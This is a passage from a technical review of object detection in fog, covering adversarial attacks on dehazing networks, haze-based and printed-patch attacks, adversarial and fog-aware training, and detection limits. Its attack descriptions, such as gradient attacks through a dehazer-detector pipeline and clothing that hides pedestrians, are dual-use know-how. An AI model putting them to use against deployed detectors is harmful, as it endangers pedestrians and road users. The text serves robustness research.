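Putting a dehazing network in front of a detector gives an attacker a second model to fool. The dehazer is also a neural network, so PGD can find pixel changes that raise its error. A pale grey area may be a pale wall nearby or a dark wall behind fog, and the scattering model fits both. The dehazer distinguishes between the two using cues it learned in training, and a faint pattern that changes the result can alter the brightness of a whole region. This risk adds to the amplification by 1/t, which affects even a perfect dehazer.

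### Attacking the dehazer

An attacker who wants to spoil a dehazed image needs something to measure the damage against, but rarely has a clear photograph of the same scene. Gui, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Image Dehazing Models by First Order Gradient*, avoid the problem by using the network's own output. Their main attack runs the dehazer R on the hazy image x and then searches for a perturbation that moves the output as far as possible from that first result:

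δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇‖R(x + δ) − R(x)‖²), −ε, +ε )

The search must start from random noise, because at δ = 0 the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero. A version that measures the damage against the true clear image usually lowers PSNR slightly more. Another version perturbs only the areas where the dehazer removes more haze than average, and does nearly as much harm. The haze-preserving attack pulls the output towards the hazy input, so the dehazer appears to do nothing.

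Gui and colleagues ran these attacks on six dehazing networks, using ten steps of 2/255 each. At a budget of 8/255, each step is a quarter of the budget, which was the step size that did the most damage to detectors in the tests of Li, Chen and Hu. On foggy Cityscapes scenes, the six networks scored between 30.4 and 35.1 dB without an attack. The main attack lowered this to between 14.8 and 16.0 dB at a budget of 2/255, and to between 9.7 and 14.0 dB at 8/255. For MSBDN, the larger budget raised the typical error from about 8 brightness levels to about 71, so a perturbation of at most 8 levels changed the output by about eight times as much. Exact dehazing would amplify the perturbation that strongly only where an eighth of the light gets through the fog. More light than that gets through from nearby road and cars, so the attack probably also changes the network's estimate of the fog.

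Under the haze-preserving attack at 8/255, five of the six networks scored between 14.85 and 14.91 dB, as expected if each returned the hazy image almost unchanged. If the hazy images themselves score about 14.9 dB, the main attack at 8/255 made every dehazer worse than using none.

Random noise of the same size did much less harm to most networks than the attack did. MSBDN scored 26.1 dB with random noise, compared with 11.1 dB under attack. But random noise reduced GridDehaze's score from 30.5 to 17.2 dB, so the noise from an ordinary camera might be enough to degrade its output.

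### Adversarial training of the dehazer

Gui and colleagues then trained four of the finished networks for 40 more passes through the data to make them resist the attack. This training minimised the usual restoration error on the hazy image plus the error on its attacked version. The table gives PSNR in decibels on the foggy Cityscapes scenes before and after this training.

| Dehazer | No attack | Attack at 8/255 |
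|---|---|---|
| 4KDehazing | 31.5 → 24.5 | 12.4 → 22.5 |
| GCANet | 31.5 → 30.1 | 10.4 → 20.9 |
| GridDehaze | 30.5 → 30.0 | 12.9 → 19.2 |
| MSBDN | 30.4 → 29.4 | 11.1 → 20.4 |

Under attack, all four now produce a better image than the raw hazy one. Three of them lose only 1.5 dB or less on unattacked images. 4KDehazing loses 7 dB, and on D-Hazy, another synthetic set, its score falls from 23.3 to 15.3 dB. It scores 15.1 dB there under attack, so it has become very stable but removes hardly any haze.

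The drop in unattacked score also depends on the attack used in training. When Gui and colleagues trained with 20 to 30 steps at a budget of 4/255, MSBDN's unattacked score on D-Hazy fell from 23.1 to 17.1 dB, although ten-step training at 8/255 had lowered it by only 0.3 dB. GridDehaze's score did not drop in the same experiment. They do not explain the difference, and the unattacked score is worth checking each time a dehazer is trained this way.

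Newer architectures have the same weakness. Vasilescu, Neacșu and Faur (2025) attacked three transformer dehazers in *Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing*. On synthetic outdoor haze, an attack with a budget of 1/255 lowered DehazeFormer-B's PSNR from 34.9 to 17.6 dB. Changing one pixel out of about 65,500 lowered it by 2.8 dB.

Their defence freezes the trained network and adds a small new layer after each transformer block. Each new layer initially passes its input through unchanged, and adversarial training then adjusts only these layers. DehazeFormer-B recovered to 26.5 dB under the 1/255 attack but lost 3.7 dB on unattacked images. At 4/255, four times the perturbation limit used in training, it scored 19.5 dB, up from 14.2 dB without the defence. A lighter variant trains only the existing bias terms and a few scaling factors, about 0.03% of the parameters.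 It reached 25.4 dB at 1/255 but lost 5.2 dB on unattacked images.

Vasilescu and colleagues also tested their networks on 50 HazyDet drone images that the networks had not been trained on. The hazy images scored 14.9 dB. DehazeFormer-B raised this to 20.3 dB, but under a 1/255 attack its output scored 12.9 dB, again worse than the untreated hazy images. A defended version scored 19.9 dB without the attack and 16.8 dB with it.

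These are all measures of image quality, which predicts detection poorly. Gui and colleagues come closest to testing detection. They fed dehazed images to a segmentation network trained on clear street scenes, and its accuracy fell when they attacked the dehazer, even though the attack did not use the segmentation network. Adversarially training the dehazer made segmentation more resistant but slightly less accurate on unattacked images. An attacker who also uses the segmentation network's gradient should be able to do more harm under the same limit on perturbation size.

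### Haze as the perturbation

Fog can itself be the attack. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *AdvHaze*, keep the scattering model and let the attacker choose its parameters. A depth network estimates the distances in a clear photograph, and gradient steps then adjust the fog density β and the atmospheric light A to raise a classifier's loss. The search starts from β = 0.1 and A = 0.9 and takes ten steps of 0.01, so neither value can move by more than 0.1. (These densities are not per metre, because the depth network gives only relative distances.)

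The attack succeeded on only 3% to 9% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the classifier, when it used one haze density and one brightness for the whole picture. Gao and colleagues then let both values vary across the picture, smoothing the variation so that the result still looked like drifting haze, and the success rate rose to between 96% and nearly 100%.

The low success rate for uniform haze suggests that an attacker gains little by tuning its two parameters. It does not show that the classifiers can cope with thick fog, because the attacker could change the haze only within a narrow range. In the locally varying version, the attacker chooses thousands of values, and the resulting pattern could not be produced in real air. An attacker with access to the digital image could still add it, and a person might mistake the result for weather.

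Gao and colleagues tested four image classifiers but no detectors. A detector might be harder to fool with haze, because the haze would have to hide or change every object in the scene. It might also be easier to fool, because distant objects already have little contrast.

### Digital perturbations and printed patches in fog

Whether fog helps an attacker depends on where the attack enters the scattering formula. A digital perturbation arrives after the camera has recorded the fog:

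I = J t + A (1 − t) + δ

It keeps its full strength at every distance while the contrast of the objects shrinks, so fog favours the attacker. A printed patch p is part of the scene, and fog fades it like everything else:

I = (J + p) t + A (1 − t)

Suppose the dark and light areas of a patch differ by 200 brightness steps. In the fog of the earlier example, with β = 0.02 per metre, the difference falls to 164 steps at 10 metres and 27 at 100 metres. The wearer's outline fades by the same factor, so the patch is as strong relative to the person as in clear air. An exact dehazer would restore both, and so would remove any protection the fog had given against the patch.

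Patches also lose their effect with distance even without fog, because they cover fewer pixels. *DOEPatch* (2023) reports tests in which patches weakened at medium distances and had no effect on the detector at long range. A patch may therefore already fail without fog at the distances where moderate fog would fade it badly.

The formula leaves out the camera's exposure. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), an indoor patch stopped working when the picture became so bright that pixel values clipped at white, and the detector then performed as well as it did without a patch. Fog brightens dark scenes, but it moves pixel values towards A and not beyond it, so clipping should matter mainly in overexposed pictures.

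### Why patches sometimes do better in fog

A recent simulation suggests that low visibility can help the person wearing the patch. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed patterned clothing that hides pedestrians from cameras mounted above a street. They tested five versions, each optimised against a different detector, in five kinds of simulated weather. The scenes come from the software in *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which found that weather, distance and viewing angle easily change the outcome of physical attacks.

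A failure here means the detector misses the pedestrian, gives the wrong class, or returns a confidence or overlap of 0.5 or less. The table shows averages over the five patterns.

| Simulated weather | Failures without pattern (%) | Failures with pattern (%) | AP without pattern | AP with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 5.6 | 36.8 | 71.4 | 49.1 |
| Hard rain | 6.9 | 32.5 | 69.2 | 56.5 |
| Clear night | 30.6 | 70.2 | 48.4 | 32.8 |
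| Fog | 26.4 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 30.9 |
| Foggy rain | 13.9 | 65.2 | 60.5 | 30.1 |

The most successful pattern produced a failure rate of 79% in fog and in foggy rain, compared with 46% in sun. Much of the difference could be because fog also lowers the detector's confidence scores for ordinary pedestrians, so a drop that would leave a score above 0.5 in sun takes it below 0.5 in fog. The AP results support this explanation, since AP doesn't depend on a single threshold. The patterns lowered AP by 22 points in both sun and fog, but raised the failure rate by 31 points in sun and 41 in fog.

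Foggy rain does not fit so well. Without a pattern, the detector did better there than in fog alone, yet the patterns lowered its AP by 30 points, so they seem to have become more effective. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower success in sunshine to bright reflections. Diffuse light might therefore help the patterns, but that alone would not explain why hard rain did not help them too.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks. Each pattern has 3,600 images, or 720 for each kind of weather, but nearly all the failure rates are multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the images come in groups of ten that succeed or fail together. For unpatterned pedestrians, that would mean failures in 19 of 72 distinct views in fog and 10 of 72 in foggy rain. This difference is too small to support much theory. The cameras were also only 8 to 12 metres away, where even fog with β = 0.02 lets through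 about 80% of the light, so the simulation provides little evidence about patches that fog has substantially faded.

An experiment with real smoke had a broadly similar result. *RAUCA* (2024) covered 1:12 scale model cars with five printed camouflage patterns and photographed them at noon and in fog from a smoke machine. YOLOv3's AP on the plain car fell from 81.0 at noon to 72.1 in fog. With three of the patterns it fell from 38.2 to 15.8, from 25.3 to 16.3 and from 25.2 to 20.0, so these patterns hid the car better in fog. With the other two, it rose by 1.5 points for one and fell by 1.5 points for the other.

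Only the first of these drops is clearly larger than the 9 points that the plain car lost, but all three are larger as a share of the noon score. Whether fog made the patterns more effective therefore depends on the measure. There were 120 foggy photographs of each car, and the researchers could not keep the smoke equally thick, which alone might explain the differences between patterns.

Designing a patch for varied weather seems to help only in some settings. In *RAUCA*, varying the sun and fog during optimisation made the camouflage stronger when the renderer could reproduce the weather on the car itself, but slightly weaker with a simpler renderer. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) found no benefit from weather effects during optimisation. Its patches still worked on weather-altered images, lowering mAP from 34.2 to between 6.4 and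 13.5.

### Cleaning the image, and testing the whole pipeline

A network similar to those that remove haze might also remove adversarial perturbations. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, placed an autoencoder in front of YOLOv5. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it, which is meant to discard faint patterns. Theirs has a single compression layer that halves the resolution, and they trained it only on clean images.

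The results on 999 COCO images with vehicles were modest:

| Input to YOLOv5 | mAP | AP50 | AP at 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 28.9 | 48.6 | 30.0 |
| Attacked | 16.4 | 27.8 | 16.8 |
| Attacked, then rebuilt | 17.0 | 30.8 | 16.0 |

The abstract reports a 3.7% recovery in mAP, which is the 0.6-point gain divided by the attacked score. The attack had lowered mAP by 12.5 points, so the autoencoder recovered about a twentieth of the loss. AP at 75% overlap fell, presumably because halving the resolution blurs the edges that the detector needs to place a box precisely. Song and colleagues give no score for clean images passed through the autoencoder, so it is unknown how much accuracy those images would lose if it ran all the time.

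The attack was also easy to defend against. It added Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics, and used no gradient from either network. Song and colleagues say they did not test an attacker who knows about the autoencoder. They also argue that steps that are random or have no gradient are hard to get around, but an attacker can often do so by averaging the gradient over many random draws, or by replacing a step that has no gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

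For a dehazer R followed by a detector D, an attacker who knows both computes the gradient of the detection loss through the two together:

∇ₓ L( D(R(x)), y ) = (∂R/∂x)ᵀ · ∇ᵣ L( D(r), y ), with r = R(x)

The last factor shows which changes to the dehazed image would hurt the detector, and the matrix ∂R/∂x relates them to changes in the hazy image. Leaving out either factor makes the pipeline look safer than it is. A perturbation computed on the detector alone may stop working once the dehazer alters it in ways the attacker did not plan for. One computed on the dehazer alone, as in the experiments of Gui and colleagues, may use its perturbation budget on changes that barely affect detection, such as discolouring the road. In either case, the pipeline may score well only because the attack was weak, as happened with RobustDet.

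Pipelines that turn the dehazer on only in fog also need a test that targets the switch. The switch has no useful gradient where it flips, so the attacker should try each setting separately, looking for a perturbation that both forces that setting and fools the detector. The evaluator should also run the same attack on the detector without a dehazer. If the detector alone does better on attacked foggy images, the dehazer is a liability under attack, even if it helps in ordinary fog.

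### Training against fog and an attack at once

A detector that has to withstand both problems needs training images that contain both. Extending the earlier formula for adversarial training gives

min over θ of E [ max over (β, A) in W of max over |δ| ≤ ε of L( f_θ( J t + A (1 − t) + δ ), y ) ], with t = exp(−β d)

Here W is the range of fog that the detector should handle, and f_θ is either the detector alone or the dehazer and detector together. The outer choice sets the fog, and the inner one finds the perturbation that does the most harm in that fog. A printed patch p would be added to J inside the formula, as J + p, with a limit on its area in place of ε.

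Training on the exact outer maximum would work poorly, because the fog that raises the loss most will usually be the densest in W, and the detector would train mainly on images in which distant objects have vanished. Drawing β and A at random from realistic weather avoids this. Uniform haze gave weak results in *AdvHaze*, which also suggests that searching over β and A would add little. The training mixture should still include clear images and unattacked foggy ones, just as Gui and colleagues kept unattacked hazy images when they trained their dehazers.

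A fixed ε is also a problem because a perturbation of that size can erase a distant car in fog while the label still marks the car as present. One remedy is to scale the budget by the transmission t, to εt at each pixel. The perturbation then stays in proportion to the object's contrast, as a printed pattern does. But a digital attacker need not keep to the smaller budget, so the detector would remain vulnerable to digital attacks at long range.

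Several published experiments cover parts of this objective. Adversarial Defense Teacher and the PGD-trained YOLOv8 of Zhao et al. were trained on attacked foggy images, but their published scores are for unattacked images. Gui et al. and Vasilescu et al. trained dehazers on attacked hazy images but did not measure detection. PBCAT trains a detector against adversarial patches in clear air. None of these experiments gives a detector's accuracy on foggy images under an attack computed through the whole system.

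Training time depends mostly on how thorough the search for the worst case is. Ten-step PGD takes 11 passes per weight update. Choosing the fog at random adds almost nothing to this, since a depth network has to process each photograph only once. Running a full PGD search in each of three fog densities and training on the worst result takes 3 × 10 + 1 = 31 passes. A dehazer in front of the detector slows every pass. If it triples the time, as ConvIR did with RT-DETR, the 31 passes take about as long as 90 would without it.

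With the FreeAT shortcut, training with random fog should take little longer than the 34 hours that Faster R-CNN needed on COCO with eight graphics cards. If ten-step PGD again takes ten times as long as FreeAT, the search over three fog densities would take about 40 days on the same cards, or four months with a dehazer. A YOLO detector would also need an adversarially pre-trained backbone first.

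## Training on foggy images, and results across fog densities and datasets

Fog-aware training replaces some of a detector's clear training images with foggy ones and keeps the detector, loss and labels the same. Of the ways to prepare a detector for fog, it requires the least computation. It needs no search for perturbations and no second network, so training takes about as long as usual and the detector runs at its normal speed.

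Training on foggy images also pushes a detector in the opposite direction from adversarial training. In fog, a detector lowers its loss by responding to outlines that differ from the background by only a few brightness steps, while adversarial training rewards it for ignoring differences of that size. None of the detector tests below includes an attack, so they do not show whether this training makes a detector easier to fool.

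### Rendering, mixing and choosing the fog

Labelled photographs of real fog are scarce, so most groups add synthetic fog to clear ones. *Toward Improving Robustness of Object Detectors against Domain Shift* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2024) does this while the detector trains. For each photograph, the Monodepth2 network estimates the depth at every pixel. The program then randomly selects a fog density β between 1 and 3 and a fog brightness between 150 and 255, and applies the atmospheric scattering model.

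*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues, 2026) rescales estimated distances to run from 0 to 1 and uses five fog densities (β) from 0.4 to 3.6. As in *AdvHaze*, these densities apply to relative distances, not metres. The transmission at the farthest point is 0.67 in the thinnest fog and 0.027 in the thickest. Foggy Cityscapes measures distance in metres, and its densest fog has a β of only 0.06, so a value of β means little without its distance scale.

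Even a visibility in metres can be ambiguous, because papers define the limit of visibility differently. *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, by Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues, computes β as 3.912 divided by the visibility, which puts the limit at a transmission of 0.02. Sakaridis and colleagues use 2.996, which puts it at 0.05. Fog with a stated visibility of 150 metres is therefore about 30% denser under Gupta and Kotlyar's definition.

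Researchers also have to choose how much of the training set to fog and how thickly. Common choices are to fog half the images and to pick each image's fog density at random from a fixed list, with equal probability. *FogDrive* (2026) is a set of about 133,000 frames from a driving simulator, which can render the same scene in clear air and in several grades of fog. In its experiments, detectors trained on several densities did better than detectors trained on one, probably because training on a single density fits a detector to one level of contrast.

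### Ten fog levels for a drone detector

The most detailed measurements of what detectors gain and lose from training on foggy images come from research on detecting intruding drones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained two copies of YOLOv5m, a medium-sized one-stage detector, on video frames from the Anti-UAV300 dataset. One copy trained only on clear frames, and the other trained on equal numbers of clear and foggy frames, with the fog drawn evenly from ten levels between β = 0.05 and β = 0.14. The test frames came from 91 separate videos, and they repeated each training run three times.

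The table gives COCO's stricter average AP for seven of the eleven test conditions.

| Test fog | Clear-trained | Fog-aware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| β = 0.05 | 37.3 | 49.6 |
| β = 0.07 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| β = 0.09 | 8.8 | 40.8 |
| β = 0.11 | 4.7 | 31.4 |
| β = 0.13 | 2.9 | 16.5 |
| β = 0.14 | 2.2 | 9.3 |

The clear-trained detector loses 54.5 points in total, 19 of them in the lightest fog, so a test with only one clear and one very foggy condition would not show this early drop. The fog-aware detector loses only 2 points in the lightest fog. At β = 0.10 it scores 36.5, about the same as the clear-trained detector at β = 0.05, so training on fog roughly doubles the fog density the detector can tolerate. Its score still falls from 51.5 in clear air to 9.3 in the heaviest fog.

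Both detectors fail by missing drones. The clear-trained one finds 92% of them in clear air and 38% at β = 0.07. The remaining boxes are still well placed, with a mean IoU of about 0.75 at every fog level. Confidence drops first, and from about β = 0.09 the clear-trained detector has no confident correct detections left, while many of the fog-aware detector's correct boxes still score around 0.8.

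Fog-aware training lowered the stricter AP in clear air by 5.2 points, or about 9%. Levy Birkental and colleagues attribute this to false alarms, but recall fell almost as much as precision, from 91.9% to 89.6% compared with 97.1% to 94.6%. AP50 fell by only 1.8 points, so much of the drop seems to come from boxes that fit the drone less tightly. Adversarial training with the best available backbone lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 on PASCAL VOC by almost 11 points. The datasets are too different for an exact comparison, but fog-aware training appears to reduce accuracy much less.

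These results are close to a best case, because the fog-aware detector was trained and tested on the same ten fog levels. The fog is also crude. As in VOC-FOG, a formula makes it thickest in the centre of the frame, where the camera operators kept most of the drones. As a check, the group tested the clear-trained detector in uniform fog. It scored 49.2 at the lightest level and 11.4 at the heaviest, better than in the centred fog but with the same early drop.

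The formula also makes the comparison of drone sizes hard to interpret, because it does not account for distance. In real fog, a more distant drone looks smaller and has more fog in front of it. Levy Birkental and colleagues expected fog to reduce detection of small drones most, but concluded that it did not. The clear-trained detector lost between 96% and 98% of its AP on small, medium and large drones alike. However, even with fog that did not vary with distance, the fog-aware detector lost 87% of its AP on small drones and 77% on large ones.

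### Restoring the image or training on fog

Pouladi and colleagues compared fog-aware training with dehazing, again for detecting drones in the sky, but with fog rendered from estimated depth. They trained three sizes of YOLO11 on a set of 5,834 images, with 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the training images foggy. Each foggy image replaced its clear version, so the training set stayed the same size. They tested every detector on clear images, on images with five densities of fog, and on the same foggy images after dehazing.

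For dehazing, the study used DehazeFormer, which had the highest PSNR of four methods at every fog density, from 39.3 dB in the thinnest fog to 23.9 dB in the thickest. DehazeFormer had been trained on fog from the same program, so the comparison favoured dehazing.

Dehazing helped detectors trained only on clear images, especially in moderate and dense fog, but never restored their clear-air scores. Fog-aware training helped more, and more consistently. Most of its benefit came from raising the share of foggy training images from zero to 30%, and the larger shares gave similar results. For detectors trained on fog, dehazing the input made little difference and was sometimes slightly harmful. In *FogDrive*'s simulated street scenes, training directly on foggy images also beat dehazing before detection, and PSNR and SSIM did not predict which dehazer would help.

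Pouladi and colleagues show the detection scores only as graphs, but give numbers for tracking, which links the detector's boxes from frame to frame. The usual tracking score, MOTA, is 100% minus the number of misses, false alarms and identity mix-ups as a percentage of the true objects. The next table gives MOTA for one test video and one tracker.

| Detector and training images | β = 1.6, foggy | β = 1.6, dehazed | β = 3.6, foggy | β = 3.6, dehazed |
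|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n, clear | 26.5 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 27.7 |
| YOLO11n, half foggy | 98.8 | 98.8 | 56.6 | 66.3 |
| YOLO11n, all foggy | 98.8 | 97.6 | 57.8 | 49.4 |
| YOLO11s, clear | 98.8 | 97.6 | 0.0 | 63.9 |
| YOLO11s, half foggy | 98.8 | 98.8 | 57.8 | 10.8 |
| YOLO11s, all foggy | 98.8 | 98.8 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

In the densest fog, both clear-trained detectors lose the drone completely, and dehazing recovers part of the track. For the fog-aware detectors, dehazing can raise the score slightly or lower it sharply, in one case from 57.8 to 10.8. The individual scores are not very reliable, though. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/83, so the video probably contains only 83 labelled drone positions, all from one flight of one drone.

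Both detectors trained entirely on foggy images scored 100% on this video in clear air. This may be because the thinnest fog in their training images lets through at least two thirds of the light and looks much like clear air.

### From rendered fog to photographs

All of these gains come from rendered fog. The following table compares them with results on real photographs. Each cell gives the score without foggy training images, then with them. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025) added dense fog to clear photographs with Instruct Pix2Pix, an image generator that edits pictures from written instructions, instead of using the scattering model.

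| Detector | Clear images | Synthetic fog | Real fog | Real test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 (Tran and colleagues) | 41.6 → 42.7 | 36.2 → 41.9 | 72.5 → 77.9 | Foggy Driving |
| Faster R-CNN (Gurbindo and colleagues) | 63.5 → 72.8 | 63.5 → 78.1 | 42.9 → 44.9 | ACDC |
| YOLOv10, medium (Gurbindo and colleagues) | 37.5 → 37.2 | 39.5 → 49.3 | 25.5 → 25.6 | ACDC |
| YOLOv10, nano (Gurbindo and colleagues) | 27.1 → 26.0 | 30.2 → 39.1 | 20.7 → 18.6 | ACDC |
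| YOLOv5, depth-based fog (Gupta and colleagues) | 48.2 → 48.3 | – | 51.9 → 51.5 | DAWN |
| YOLOv5, style transfer (Gupta and colleagues) | 48.2 → 48.0 | – | 51.9 → 52.1 | DAWN |

Gurbindo and colleagues' results in the synthetic column come from a separate experiment in a driving simulator, where training on edited images raised the score in fog by 9 to 15 points. In the experiment with real photographs, Faster R-CNN gained 2 points in fog, the medium YOLOv10 gained nothing and the smallest one lost 2. Each test condition had 250 images, and resampling them moved each fog score by 1.1 to 1.7 points, so none of these differences is clearly more than chance. Faster R-CNN gained 9 points on clear images, far more than in fog, so most of what it learned from the edited images was not specific to fog.

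One possible reason is that image generators can remove objects or invent new ones when they edit a picture. The group therefore checked the pictures by hand and threw away about 30% of the foggy street photographs. Fog rendered by formula can remove an object, such as a cyclist, only by being thick enough to hide it.

The gain that Tran and colleagues report is almost as large on Foggy Driving (5.3 points) as on synthetic haze (5.7 points). In an older result listed by Taylor and colleagues, car AP on the 33 finely labelled images of Foggy Driving also rose, from 30.5 to 35.3, after Sakaridis and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on rendered fog. But Foggy Driving is so small that a few objects can change a mean over classes by several points. The car result is more reliable in that respect because cars are common, though it comes from only a third of the images. The detector of Tran and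 colleagues also achieved its higher score partly by producing more false alarms, since recall rose from 82% to 88% while precision fell from 32% to 31%.

On DAWN, foggy training images made no noticeable difference. Gupta and colleagues added about 1,000 images of each kind of bad weather to the clear part of BDD100K and tried three ways of making them: a depth-based formula, a generative network, and style transfer, which repaints one photograph in the style of another. In DAWN's fog, detectors trained with each method scored within about a point of one trained on clear images alone. Training with real bad-weather photographs gave a score of 52.3, only 0.4 higher than clear images alone. Ordinary augmentation with colour changes, blur and blended images had already raised the clear-trained detector's score from 50.6 to 51.9, a larger gain than any of the weather images gave. The foggy images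 may have been too few to matter in such a large training set. DAWN may also be a weak test of fog, because the clear-trained detector scored higher there than on clear street photographs from another dataset.

The same study tested six dehazers as a preprocessing step for a detector trained on clear images. One raised the detector's score in real fog by 0.2 points, and the other five lowered it by 1.4 to 23 points.

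RTTS has far more labelled objects than Foggy Driving or DAWN, and the gains on it are modest but fairly consistent. In LR-YOLO's ablation, training on synthetic haze seems to have raised YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 by about 4 points each. Taylor and colleagues list a smaller gain for YOLOv3, from 28.8 to 30.8. They also warn about methods tuned on rendered fog. DA-Detect, a domain-adversarial detector, had raised the score on Foggy Cityscapes from 23.4 to 42.3, but when they ran it on the real fog of DAWN, it scored 20.4, compared with 21.4 for what appears to be the detector without adaptation.

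Detectors that gain 10 or 15 points on rendered fog have therefore usually gained only 0 to 5 points on photographs. Real foggy images help more where they exist. For example, 400 photographs added 10 points to a drone detector's score on HazyDet. Mohamed and Huang set up a good test of combining rendered and real fog. They train on rendered fog, fine-tune on real foggy scenes from another country, and split the real images by scene so that nearly identical video frames cannot appear in both the training and test sets.

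### Detectors that never trained on fog

Some detectors trained only on clear images lose little accuracy in real fog. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC's street scenes without adaptation. They scored the detectors by AP50, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

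| Detector | Clear | Fog | Night | People only, clear → fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 60.8 | 25.6 | 53.2 → 46.3 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 62.7 → 56.1 |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 68.8 | 31.7 | 63.9 → 57.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 60.0 | 27.8 | 49.5 → 44.8 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 27.1 | 10.4 | 18.7 → 16.6 |

Darkness cuts the scores by half or more, while fog changes them by at most 3%, except for Faster R-CNN, whose score rises by more. This is weak evidence that fog is harmless, because the clear images come from BDD100K and the foggy ones from ACDC, so the comparison mixes the effect of fog with every other difference between the two datasets. The foggy set has 490 images and only 23 buses, yet the bus class makes up a quarter of the average score, and all five detectors scored higher on buses in fog than in clear air. Every detector scored 9% to 13% lower in fog on people,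 who are smaller. ACDC's fog may also be fairly thin at the distances where most of the labelled objects are, but the study does not report its density.

Gurbindo and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN on clear BDD100K images and tested it in ACDC's fog, where its average AP50 fell from 63.5 to 42.9. Most of the disagreement with Mahin and colleagues comes from the choice of objects. Gurbindo's average includes traffic signs and traffic lights, whose AP50 fell from about 60 to 27 for signs and 23 for lights. ACDC has no boxes for these, so the group derived them from pixel-level labels, and the derived boxes may not match the hand-drawn ones in BDD100K. AP50 fell by 6 points for vehicles and 7.5 for pedestrians, the classes that resemble those of Mahin and colleagues.

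### Where the object disappears

No amount of training can find an object that has left no trace in the image. If an object differs from its background by C brightness steps in clear air, it differs by C exp(−βd) at distance d. Let c be the smallest difference that stands out from the camera's noise. The object then becomes undetectable beyond

d_max = ln(C / c) / β

For a car that differs from the road by 51 steps, noise of 2 steps and a fog density of 0.02 per metre, this gives 162 metres, slightly more than the meteorological visibility of 150 metres. Because the range grows only with the logarithm of contrast over noise, a car with twice the contrast or a camera with half the noise extends it by only 35 metres. Halving the fog density doubles the range.

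A detector can extend this range somewhat by averaging over many pixels. Averaging over 400 pixels reduces random noise from 2 brightness steps to 0.1, and the formula then gives 312 metres. This can work even though pixel values are rounded to whole steps, because a little noise makes the pixels flip between neighbouring values in proportions that preserve the average. In a very smooth image without noise, rounding erases any difference well below one step. Even with noise, 312 metres is optimistic, because a distant car covers few pixels, image compression discards faint detail, and real fog is patchy.

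The heaviest fog in the study by Levy Birkental and colleagues probably crosses this limit. Their formula appears to be the one used for VOC-FOG, which also has a fog brightness of 0.5. If they applied it to frames 1,920 pixels wide, the transmission in the centre is 11% at β = 0.05 and 0.2% at β = 0.14. A drone that differs from the sky by 100 brightness steps in clear air would then differ by 11 steps in the lightest fog. In the heaviest, it would differ by a fifth of a step at the centre and still by less than one step 250 pixels away. Rounding would remove most such drones from the image, so the fog-aware detector's last 9 points may come largely from drones nearer the edge.

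They note that WARLearn, a method that trains YOLOv3 to produce similar features in clear and foggy images, kept a stable score over the same ten values of β. They attribute the difference from their own results to the task, because a drone against plain sky has little contrast to lose. The difference may also come from image size, which affects transmission in the VOC-FOG formula. In the centre of a photograph 500 pixels wide, transmission at β = 0.14 is 4%, about 20 times as much as in the wide video frame, so the two tests may have used different amounts of fog.

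Training on images beyond the limit can do harm. If fog has erased a drone, the image looks the same as empty sky but is still labelled with a box. The detector can lower its loss only by guessing, such as by reporting a faint drone in the middle of the frame, where most drones appear. This could account for some of the false alarms in clear air, although nobody has tested it. A program that renders fog computes the transmission at every labelled object, so it could drop the labels of objects whose contrast has fallen below one or two steps of pixel brightness.

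### A threshold for each kind of weather

Lowering the operator's confidence threshold in fog recovers some of the missed objects without any retraining. Taylor and colleagues choose the threshold τ with conformal risk control, a statistical method that limits the average share of missed objects. They take n labelled images from one kind of weather, compute the mean share R(τ) of objects missed at each threshold, and pick the highest τ that satisfies

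(n / (n + 1)) R(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted share of misses. The extra term 1/(n + 1) allows for the possibility that the next image is one in which the detector misses everything. With α = 20% and 128 calibration images, the measured share must not exceed 19.4%.

On DAWN, a single threshold for all weather exceeded the 20% limit on misses in fog in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the share of misses between 18.8% and 19.4%, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On night-time images from BDD100K, meeting the same limit produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make a detector useless for most purposes.

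The guarantee covers an average over images like those used for calibration. If thin and dense fog were equally common, a detector could miss 5% of objects in thin fog and 35% in dense fog and still meet a 20% limit for fog overall. The drone experiment, in which recall fell from 92% to 38% over a small range of densities, suggests that such differences can be large. The system must also detect that it is in fog, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not distinguish fog from other weather.

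They therefore propose deciding box by box. A second model estimates the probability p that a box contains a real object, and the system keeps the box if

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

where λ is the number of false alarms that the operator would accept to avoid one miss. With λ = 10, it keeps boxes with a probability of at least 9.1%. This model trained on BDD100K, and in DAWN's fog its estimates were too low, as 17% of the boxes near that cut-off were real. The group plans to correct the estimates separately for each condition. So far, however, giving each kind of weather its own threshold has not improved the balance between misses and false alarms. It changed the total cost by no more than 3% in either direction.

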